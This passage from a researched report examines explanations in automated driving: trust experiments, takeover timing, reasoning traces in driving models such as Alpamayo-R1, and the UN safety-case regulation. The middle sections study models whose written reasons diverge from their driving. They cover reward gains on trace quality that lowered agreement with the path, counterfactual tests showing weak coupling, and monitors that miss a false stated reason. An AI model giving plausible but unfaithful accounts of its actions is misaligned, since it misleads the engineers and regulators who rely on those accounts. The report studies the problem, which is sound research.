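The fall in confidence surprised the researchers, because the driving had not changed. Mistakes that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them reduced confidence further, by about half a point.

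The participants' reaction may have been reasonable. If the same software detects the pedestrian and supplies the explanation, then an explanation that mentions a cyclist instead is evidence of poor detection, which may matter at the next junction. The mistake is much weaker evidence about the driving if a separate program writes the explanations. The participants could not know which was the case, and a passenger in a robotaxi can't either.

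The effect may be larger here than on the road, because participants watched the same scene three times and had nothing to do except compare it with the explanation. The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it does not show that a correct one is better than none. But it shows that frequent, obvious mistakes do harm. A company whose software often confuses cyclists with pedestrians would probably do better if its explanations mentioned neither.

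### Trust in a car that is wrong

Most of these experiments treat higher trust as a good result, but it is good only if the car deserves it. Overtrust can be more dangerous than distrust, because a driver who trusts the car more than its abilities justify may not intervene when it makes a mistake. The better test of an explanation is whether people rely on the car when it is right but not when it is wrong.

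None of these experiments can answer that question. The cars drove properly in the studies by Du, Omeiza, Kaufman and Hamid and their colleagues, so participants could never rely on a car that was about to make a mistake. Koo's study comes closest, because the bare announcement seems to have made drivers leave too much to the car, but the automatic braking in that study also worked as intended.

Research on other kinds of AI suggests that explanations can make people trust a system too much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations from language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether or not the answers were correct. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and paid little attention to its content. When the AI was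 wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Kaufman's results appear to contradict this, since wrong explanations reduced trust sharply. That is probably because almost anyone can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. Kaufman and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast driving with medical diagnosis, where only an expert would notice the error. But many mistakes in driving explanations are harder to notice. A passenger looking at a phone doesn't see who is crossing. Even an attentive passenger will believe an explanation that names a real pedestrian when something else made the car brake. Mistakes that passengers don't notice may well increase their trust.

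One remedy in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* is to make users stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. Unlike a doctor reading a scan, a driver with seven seconds to take the wheel doesn't have time for this.

All the driving studies also used simulators, virtual reality or videos, in which nobody could get hurt, but experiments in real traffic are possible. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, observed 144 people in automated vehicles on the road and found that breathing, camera and voice recordings were practical and reliable for inferring how passengers felt. They did not set out to test explanations, but the same methods could show whether the anxiety that Omeiza's participants reported also occurs in a real car.

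### Drivers who must take over and passengers who cannot

Some automated cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. In a robotaxi, there may be nobody in that seat. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues argue that cars that hand over control need transparency for the handover itself, whereas in cars that can handle every situation, the main purpose of transparency is trust and comfort.

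A standby driver has only a few seconds to both hear an explanation and take over. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers doing a memory task at 100 km/h got the takeover request seven seconds, or 194 metres, before they would reach a collision ahead. If they waited for the end of a ten-word explanation, they would have three seconds and 83 metres left. They can look up and reach for the wheel while they listen, but the request has to come first and the reason has to be short.

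In another simulator experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better awareness of the situation responded to takeover requests more quickly. An explanation could supply some of that awareness, particularly if it came early (such as "Roadworks in one kilometre"). This is an inference, because the experiment measured the effect of awareness, and Du's measured the effect of early explanations on trust rather than on takeovers.

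In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Du's group summarises, explanations given after the takeover request did not raise trust, but drivers felt that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. That understanding might help them at the next takeover. Training before the drive may help more, because an instructor can take as long as the lesson needs and let the driver practise. Tekkesinoglu's review cites a study in which trained drivers reacted faster in emergencies than untrained ones, and their trust in the automation was more accurate.

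A robotaxi passenger doesn't need to react quickly, so an explanation can come after the car brakes, as Hamid's delayed messages did. For the same reason, the explanation is less valuable, though it may help the passenger decide whether to use the service again.

### Explanations as a safety measure

Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, in *Explain It for Safety*, make the stronger claim that explanations can reduce risk if they reach the right recipient at the right time. In their main example, an automated car meets a sudden obstacle. It can brake and hit the obstacle, steer into the roadside barrier, or move into the opposite lane, where another automated car is approaching. The other car could make room by moving over, but its goals are to keep its speed and stay away from the edge of the road, which may be slippery.

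They analyse this as a game between the two cars. Either car could achieve its goals if it controlled the other, but no plan achieves the goals of both. Information can resolve this conflict. If the second car learns that the first can't avoid the obstacle any other way, slowing down and moving over may become its best option. The conflict may also rest on a false belief that the edge is slippery.

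Under the proposal, engineers would do this analysis while they design the car. They would model each dangerous conflict from their hazard analysis as a game, then check whether an ideal explanation could lower the risk to a tolerable level. If it could, the car would have to be able to give that explanation, and the company could use this in its safety case.

The word "ideal" is too strong. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h close a gap of 111 metres in the four seconds it takes to say a ten-word sentence. The software in the oncoming car could use a radio message in that time, but a human driver would get little from a spoken one. The argument works better in another of the paper's examples, where an automated car at a traffic light is blocking an ambulance and needs the cars around it to make space. Everyone nearby is stationary or slow, so a human driver has time to understand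 why they should move.

Even there, a request such as "Please move forward" might be as effective without a reason as with one. None of the experiments above tested this. Koo's came closest. Its drivers ran off the road less often when a reason accompanied the announcement, but those given only a reason did no better than those told nothing.

Inside the car, the argument applies to people who can still act. They include the standby driver, provided the message is early or very short, and a robotaxi passenger about to open the door into the path of a bicycle, who needs to hear only "Wait, cyclist". The argument doesn't apply to a passenger in an emergency stop, for whom good braking and a seat belt do far more than any explanation.

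### What riders see

A screen avoids some of the problems of speech, because it can show several things at once and passengers can ignore it. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, notes that displays in automated vehicles sometimes showed the surroundings as the car perceived them and its planned path, but did not answer questions such as "why?", "why not?" or "what if?". Kaufman and colleagues count Waymo's and Tesla's displays among the explanation interfaces already in use.

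A picture like this gives passengers some of the confirmation that Hamid's participants missed when the voice was silent. Someone who sees a pedestrian appear on the screen knows that the car has detected a person, although a blind passenger gets nothing from it. If the car then brakes, most people will conclude that it braked for the pedestrian. They may be right, but they are inferring the reason, because the screen shows only what the car detected and where it plans to go. To display the actual reason, the car would need software that can identify it. Some newer driving models do produce sentences about their own decisions.

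## Driving models that state their reasons in words

In the simulator experiments, researchers knew why the car braked and wrote the explanations in advance. A real car needs software to produce them. In a modular system this can be simple, because a program can take "pedestrian" from the object list and "brake" from the plan and put both into a template. An end-to-end model may have no object list or plan, so engineers have trained networks to write the explanation. Some recent models generate an explanation before they output a steering command, but that order alone doesn't show that the command depends on the explanation.

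### From onlookers' guesses to a car that comments

Teaching a network to give reasons requires examples of driving with reasons attached. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues collected them for *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched dashcam videos of human drivers and imagined that they were driving instructors. They wrote what the car did in one box and why in another (*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, 2023). The resulting dataset, BDD-X, covers 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions, and researchers still use it as a benchmark. In *X-Blocks* (2026), the action and the reason together average 13.8 words, which a voice in the car would take about five and a half seconds to say.

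Kim's group then trained a second network, separate from the one that controlled the car, to write such sentences from video. The workers who wrote its training sentences had to guess the drivers' reasons, because they had not driven the cars and could not ask the people who had. "Because the light is red" was what a sensible onlooker would conclude. A network that imitates these sentences well will write what an onlooker would write, regardless of why the controller braked. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, warns that decisions and explanations in such systems do not necessarily correlate.

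Wayve's LINGO-1 also commented on driving without controlling the car. White's *Wayve pioneers new AI model for autonomous driving* (2023) describes it as a commentator that could also answer questions about the scene. It learned from Wayve's expert drivers, who talked while they drove, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*. Their comments were better evidence of why the drivers acted than an onlooker's guesses, but the comments explained human driving rather than a model's.

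Wayve's LINGO-2 is a single model that both drives and comments on its driving. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* describes how it works. A vision model turns the camera images into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model takes these tokens, along with the car's speed and route, and produces a path and a commentary. Wayve called LINGO-2 the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads, according to Automotive World's *Driving with Language*. Such a model takes in images and text and produces driving actions, usually with text.

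Sharing a network allows the words and the driving to influence each other, but does not guarantee that they will. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *SimLingo* that a driving model's answers to questions could be inconsistent with its behaviour unless those answers are grounded in its actions.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

The chip maker NVIDIA has published the fullest account of a model that writes a reason before it plans a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, plus 700,000 video segments with a written reason for what the driver did. NVIDIA calls these texts Chain of Causation traces. (Its August 2026 overview, *LLM Info*, gives a figure of 3 million traces for the same model.)

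NVIDIA designed the traces to avoid three faults it found in older datasets. Many older explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some cited events that had not happened yet, because the annotators had watched the whole video. Each trace in the new dataset must contain a decision from a fixed list. Annotators can choose at most one of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and at most one of eight about sideways movement, such as changing lanes.

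The labelling tool first shows human labellers the two seconds before a key moment, which is usually half a second before the driver starts to act. They mark anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian or a stop line. They watch the next six seconds only after marking these causes, then pick the decision and write a sentence linking it to them. People wrote or checked about a tenth of the traces. Large AI models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest, using the video and the car's recorded movements.

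The trained model's traces are typically short and specific. One from a roadworks site includes the words "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", which is much more useful than a remark about caution. The method still has the same weakness as BDD-X, because the annotators and GPT-5 infer a driver's reasons from video. Careful labelling makes those reasons more plausible and excludes causes the driver couldn't have known about, but it can't show that the driver slowed down because of a given pedestrian.

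### From text to path

The larger part of the model, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, first receives camera images and the car's recent movements and writes the trace one token at a time. A smaller network, the "action expert", then produces the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a sequence of accelerations and curves, which gives 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. In the version NVIDIA released in December 2025, the two parts have 8.2 billion and 2.3 billion parameters, according to its description, *Alpamayo 1* (2025). Alpamayo 1 is NVIDIA's later name for Alpamayo-R1.

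While it refines the path, the action expert has access to the larger model's internal representations of the trace, the images and the car's movements. The text can therefore influence the path, but the network can also plan from the images without using the text.

NVIDIA knew that imitating traces would not be enough to make the two agree. It added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts:

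- A large AI model compares the trace with the reference trace and grades it from 0 to 5.
- A simple program converts the path into basic manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the trace. The model gets 1 point if speed and direction both match and 0 otherwise, or if the program can't identify a decision in the text.
- A formula rewards paths that are close to the human driver's, smooth and free of collisions.

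NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Grade for the trace (0–5) | Agreement of trace and path (0–1) | Average distance from the human's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for the trace | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for trace and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
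| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

As the second row shows, when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the trace, the grade rose by almost half, but the path matched the trace less often than before. Anyone who judges explanations only by reading them could miss this problem. Rewarding agreement between the trace and the path corrected it, and the paths also came closer to the human driver's.

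However, that reward only checks the manoeuvre. Suppose the car slows because of a van's brake lights, but the trace reads "slow down for the pedestrian". The model still gets the reward, because the path slows and the text contains "slow down". The grade for the trace doesn't catch the mistake either, because the reference trace probably mentions the pedestrian.

### Better driving, at 70 milliseconds a decision

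Training with traces improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, NVIDIA let the model propose six paths and measured how far the best one was from the human driver's. The average distance was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on the same scenes without traces. In ordinary scenes the distance fell less, from 0.83 to 0.79 metres.

The results in simulation are less certain. NVIDIA ran 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent, with margins of two or three points on each figure. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but with margins of up to three points, that difference means little. The distance driven between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed. *LLM Info* advertises a 35 per cent reduction in close encounters, but the paper gives that figure for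 leaving the road.

None of this shows that writing a reason each time makes the car drive better. Training on reasoning traces may have made the network more responsive to pedestrians and stop lines, and that benefit could remain even if the text had no effect on the car's path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, makes this point about faster designs, which may keep the gains from training on reasoning without keeping the reasoning faithful.

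Speed is one reason to drop the reasoning trace. On a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds for each decision, just within the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit for real-time driving. Without the trace, it takes 29 milliseconds. The other 70 are spent writing 40 tokens, perhaps 30 words, so a trace twice as long would exceed the limit. A car at 50 km/h travels almost a metre in those 70 milliseconds.

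A passenger would need about twelve seconds to hear those 30 words, and in that time the model could write more than a hundred more traces. The traces are therefore most useful to engineers. NVIDIA suggests that future models might write them only in dangerous or ambiguous situations. This would save time, but engineers would have no trace to examine when the model failed to recognise the danger.

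Alpamayo 1.5 came out in 2026 and was trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the released version of Alpamayo-R1. Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August with 34 billion parameters, more than three times as many. NVIDIA's published figures show modest gains over version 1.5. The distance from the human's path fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres, and the reasoning score rose from 0.414 to 0.433. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the same reasoning test. These tests grade the path and the text separately, so a model could do well on both even if the two were unrelated.

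### Three relations between words and driving

A driving model's text can relate to its action in at least three ways.

- **Text written separately.** One network drives and another comments, as with Kim's system and LINGO-1. Changing the comment can't change the driving.
- **Text produced beside the action.** The same internal features give rise to both, but the path doesn't depend on the words. The two will often agree because they have a common source.
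- **Text that the action depends on.** The model uses what it wrote to choose the path, so different words would lead to different driving.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a very strict version of dependence, in which the images may affect the path only through the text. This means p(path | text, images) must equal p(path | text). If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the images show.

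Alpamayo-R1 doesn't meet this definition, since its action expert can use the images directly. It probably shouldn't meet it, because a sentence like "Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" doesn't give the distance to the crosswalk, and a car that planned from the sentence alone would drive badly. Engineers need only a weaker condition, that the reason in the text made a difference to the decision.

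A stated reason can be false even when the vehicle's path depends on it. A model might write "slow down for the pedestrian" in response to a van's brake lights, then slow down because it wrote "slow down". A comment from a separate network could also happen to name the right cause, even though the path doesn't depend on that comment. Checking a stated reason therefore takes two kinds of test. Editing the text while the scene stays the same shows whether the path depends on the words, and editing the scene shows whether the object named in the text matters.

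### Editing the sentence

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of four models and the scenes shown to three of them. After each model wrote its reasoning, the researchers changed the text and had the model plan a path from the changed version. In some runs they deleted the text, and in others they inserted a different decision, such as "nudge right" in place of "nudge left". Because a network can react to any change of wording, they also measured the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning and subtracted it. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

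These are the averages for the three models tested on NVIDIA's public driving data. The last column comes from a separate check on the original, unedited text.

| Model | Shift when text deleted | Shift when decision changed | Shift when cameras blanked | Path ends on the side stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
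| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

Removing AutoVLA's text affects its output more than changing the text's meaning does, which suggests that the model depends on having some text in that position but makes little use of the content. The fourth model, ORION, behaved similarly on another dataset, where changing its stated decision moved the path no more than a paraphrase did.

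Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its stated reasons. Changing the decision in the text moved the model's path 19.5 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, and moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres. Deleting the text made practically no more difference than rewording it. The model can apparently find much the same path without the text, although a false sentence can shift that path.

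Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, which may be a little harsh. Blanking the cameras is about the most drastic change anyone can make to a driving model's input, so a fifth of that effect is not negligible, and 2.1 metres is more than half the width of many lanes. A model can also do badly on the test by driving sensibly. If someone inserts "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is in the road, a safe car should rely on its cameras and stop. A small reaction to false text might therefore mean that the text has little or no influence on the driving, or that the model has compared it with the images and rejected it. The result for deleted text is harder to explain this way, because deletion leaves no false statement to reject.

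In a smaller experiment, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts that called for contradictory manoeuvres, and the model's path did not change. That experiment used a single scene, whereas Manalu's averages come from hundreds, so Manalu's study is the better guide.

### Editing the street

In the other test, Manalu's group edited the camera images to erase objects that the three models in the table had named as reasons, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. Each model then wrote a new text and planned a new path. This test would reveal whether a car braked for a van's lights while its text gave the pedestrian as the reason.

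The new texts never treated the erased object as still there, so the models weren't simply reciting likely hazards. However, the paths did not always change with the stated reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and did not report how often they occur.

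They also compared the original text with the original path. When Alpamayo 1.5 gave a direction, the path ended on that side in only 46 per cent of scenes, slightly less often than chance. Some of the mismatches are probably real, but 54 per cent is likely to overestimate how often the text is wrong, because the comparison uses only the end of the path. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary movement, so a car that moves left around a truck and then returns to its lane may end up slightly to the right of where it started, which would count as a mismatch even though the text correctly said "left".

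AutoVLA scored far higher, at 89 per cent, even though its path hardly responds to the content of its text. The score is probably high because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without either influencing the other, so agreement between them is poor evidence that the path depends on the text.

### Does better reasoning go with better driving?

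If the path depended on the text, the two should usually improve together. Foutter and colleagues, who work at Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions, tested this on 200 scenes with Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each text fitted the scene. The paths' sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the text had also improved, but the paths often got better where the text was unchanged or worse. Marco Pavone, one of the paper's senior authors, also led the Alpamayo-R1 project, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project.

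Manalu's group also describes earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning, so Song's team suggested that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". The experiment shows that a model can learn to drive without writing reasons, but a model that does write them might still use them.

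Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The questions included parked cars and other visible objects that had no effect on the driving. The models' scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their paths (−0.1), but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Answering these questions is also a different task from writing a reason before steering. Alpamayo 1.5 got 36.9 per cent right, which is worse than the 45.8 per cent expected from random guessing. Cosmos-Reason 2, the general model NVIDIA built it from, got 70.6 per cent. Training it to drive seems to have made it much worse at answering questions about causes.

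Developers could train models directly to give better reasons. Foutter's team built a critic that checks five links, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. Using the critic as a reward raised the team's faithfulness score by 4 per cent over a method that rewarded agreement between text and action. In artificial scenes with rare hazards, the resulting model responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing one. But the team acknowledges that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

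A monitor in the car could also compare the car's text with its path while driving and treat a mismatch as a warning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explores this and notes that the comparison is difficult in practice because the text refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check "yield to the cyclist", the monitor needs the cyclist's position. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss a false reason given for the right manoeuvre.

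### What the text is good for

NVIDIA argues that the traces help engineers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This is an advance for an end-to-end model. The experiments with erased objects partly support NVIDIA's claim. If Alpamayo's text mentions a pedestrian, the model has probably detected one.

They give much less support to the claim that the stated reason caused the action. On the evidence so far, an engineer should read a trace roughly like the object list of a modular system, as a record of what the software detected. The trace also includes a suggested cause, which the engineer still needs to test by running the same software on an edited recording. Heat maps and other probes of the network offer further checks, though they have their own problems.

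It may be hard to use the same software to drive the car and explain its decisions. NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, and Alpamayo 2 Super needs more than 70 gigabytes of memory. In *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the company proposes that developers use Alpamayo 2 Super to train smaller models for the car and to evaluate what they do. The smaller model may not write any text. If it brakes unexpectedly and an engineer asks the teacher why, the answer will come from a network that was not driving, as it did with Kim's system in 2018.

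## The United Nations regulation: approval by safety case

Driving models' accounts of their own decisions are not yet reliable enough to justify approving a car. Under rules that a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, the maker must justify approval by arguing in writing that the vehicle is safe and backing the argument with evidence. It must also keep checking after launch whether the argument holds.

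The forum voted on the same rules twice, because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Thirteen countries voted for GTR 26.

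### When the rules take effect

The UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of GRVA, the UN working party that drafted them, gave reporters a date of January 2027.

In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take objections from thirteen of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. A single country can still opt out.

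GTR 26 has no such date. The June vote established it, but it binds no carmaker until a country writes it into national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, says that each party is expected to begin that process and must give written notice if it decides it can't adopt the text. The United States voted in favour, but its carmakers certify their own vehicles, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, predicts that the country will almost certainly not turn the text into regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle rules, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases.

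### The competent and careful driver

An automated car must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes two of the more specific requirements from the January 2026 draft: the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", and it "shall comply with traffic rules". Sidley adds that the car must detect and respond to relevant objects, and must try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid.

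None of these requirements contains a number, such as a stopping distance or a maximum crash rate. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The last round of changes, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), mostly affected numbering and brackets, but it also altered the provisions on data recording and on what a car does when it can't continue.

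The Alliance objects that nobody has defined the careful driver with whom an authority would compare the car. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that wants stricter regulation, makes nearly the same complaint and asks for objective criteria. The standard is probably too vague, since a trade body and one of its usual critics both say so.

One proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would deal with this by asking makers to explain how they determine and apply the standard. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly, and the guidance would not favour either approach. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, a maker might calculate when an attentive driver would start to brake and show that its car brakes no later. It might instead show that the car approaches slowly, leaves enough room and waits until the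 pedestrian has crossed. From either account, the authority would learn why the maker considers the car good enough, but not why the car brakes.

The Alliance also calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be obscured and other people behave unpredictably. This objection seems weaker, because a car that hits someone who jumped out a metre ahead has arguably not caused the collision. The meaning of "cause" is open to dispute, but an authority can often settle the question from positions, speeds and traffic law, without an account of what happened inside the software.

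### Audits, tests and the file

The maker first needs a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to keep the vehicle safe throughout its life, from development to the end of its service. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company must check this system periodically. Proposed guidance covers, for example, whether the people who make safety decisions are qualified and whether the company has training plans and working channels of communication. Such an audit could find that test drivers' complaints about late braking never reach the engineers, but it could not explain why the car brakes late.

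The maker must then test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The authority assesses whether each test environment is suitable for the conclusions the maker draws from it, and the maker must understand its simulator's limits. For instance, if simulated pedestrians always walk at a constant speed, the results don't show how the car would respond to someone who hesitates at the kerb.

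The Alliance says the draft rules on simulation cover even the qualifications of individual staff but never define how much validation is enough. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the simulator still deserves close attention because most of the test cases will come from it.

The safety case brings all this together. The approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The authority may also demand demonstrations and further tests.

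### One claim, from argument to evidence

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi in a city district with speed limits of up to 50 km/h and pedestrian crossings without traffic lights. One claim in the safety case might be that, within its operational design domain (ODD), the vehicle yields to pedestrians at these crossings at least as reliably as a competent and careful driver. This example is invented, and a real safety case would contain hundreds of such claims.

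To yield, the car has to know that a crossing is ahead, detect anyone on or near it, expect that person to cross, and stop in time. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 39 metres. The company therefore has to show that the car recognises pedestrians at least 39 metres away, including at night and in rain.

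A van parked beside the crossing may hide a pedestrian until the car is only 18 metres away. The engineers make the car slow down whenever something blocks its view of the kerb, because better detection software won't help. For a distance of 18 metres, the same formula gives a speed of 9 metres per second, or about 32 km/h.

| Part of the case | What the company submits | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
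| ODD | Types of crossing, speeds, light and weather | Explains the design: where the claim applies |
| Hazard analysis | Hidden pedestrians, faded markings, people who hesitate | Explains the design: which dangers the engineers considered |
| Speed rule | The calculation for a blocked view | Explains the design: why the car should be able to stop |
| Detection tests | Share of pedestrians recognised at 39 metres | Shows performance of one part |
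| Track tests | 300 approaches with a dummy, no failures | Shows performance of the whole car |
| Simulation | 3 million varied approaches, no failures | Shows performance, if the simulator is accurate |
| Simulator check | The 300 track approaches repeated in simulation | Supports the simulation results |
| Road tests | 20,000 crossings with a safety driver | Shows performance in ordinary traffic |

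Completing 300 approaches on the track without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the car fails less than once in a hundred approaches. A car that failed once in a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300. A fleet that meets thousands of pedestrians a day needs a far lower failure rate. Three million simulated runs without a failure would support a rate below one in a million, but only for streets that resemble the simulated ones.

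The speed rule helps with streets that nobody simulated. If the car slows whenever it can't see the kerb, it should cope with a hedge or a skip as well as a van. A reviewer can check the calculation and then look for situations where it would not hold, such as an icy road where the car can't brake at 3 m/s².

However, the rule describes what the engineers intended. If a trained network has learned to slow for vans rather than for blocked views, the explanation could be false even if every test result in the table is accurate. Testers could check this by replacing the van with a hedge. An explanation of the design is therefore useful in a safety case even before anyone knows whether it is faithful, because testers can use it to decide what to test.

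Someone independent has to do this testing. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides that its car is safe. Regulation 185 lets the authority look further, but a British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them.

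### Why test miles are not enough

Judging the cars' risk of fatal crashes from their driving record alone, without the safety argument, would take far too long.

If deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that a car's true rate is no higher than r, the company has to drive so far without a death that a car with exactly that rate would have managed it only 5 per cent of the time:

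e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

The current US rate is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so n is roughly 270 million miles. A company with 100 test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about 74 years to drive that far.

This distance also assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, it rises to about 430 million miles. Even a car that is twice as safe as the average has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 270 million miles without a death. The average is the wrong standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. If competent and careful drivers cause deaths at half the average rate, the company needs about 545 million miles.

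Large fleets have since made 270 million miles a more realistic distance to cover. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a driver, but they did so after launch, over years in which the company kept changing its software. A good safety record over that distance is strong evidence that Waymo's service as a whole is safe, but weaker evidence that next month's software version will be. The International Energy Agency, cited by CTV News, counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. At 100 miles a day each, they would cover 270 million miles in about eleven months, but they belong to competing companies, and one company's record is little evidence of how safe another's cars are.

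Less serious crashes happen more often, so statistics on them become useful much sooner. For a type of crash a hundred times as common as a death, 2.7 million miles without one give the same confidence. Test driving can therefore support a claim about minor collisions before launch, but for deaths the authority has to rely on the safety case and correct its judgement later.

### Monitoring after approval

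Errors are corrected through in-service monitoring and reporting. The maker must monitor how its cars perform, investigate safety-relevant incidents and report them to the authority. According to Consumer Reports, the draft provides for prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The maker must also use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis.

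Suppose the robotaxis from the example stop late at two crossings in every 10,000. Nobody has been hurt, but in its safety case the company claimed fewer than one failure in a million. Some part of the argument is wrong, perhaps the simulator or the assumed braking, and the company has to find out which before it can fix the car or correct the claim.

The definitions of reportable events are in dispute. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that an injury needing "medical attention" might include one treated with a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car can need towing after a trivial bump if a sensor is damaged. Consumer Reports wants reports to contain more, including whether the car had left its ODD, whether a system failed, whether remote staff helped and how many miles the fleet drove. Mileage matters because ten crashes in a million miles is a hundred times the crash rate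 of ten in a hundred million.

Near misses could give earlier warning than crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on possible indicators, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of ordinary American drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash 88.3 per cent of the time and time to collision 83.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A company could use these indicators to find out that its cars follow too closely, but engineers would still have to work out why.

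### Whether anyone must explain a single decision

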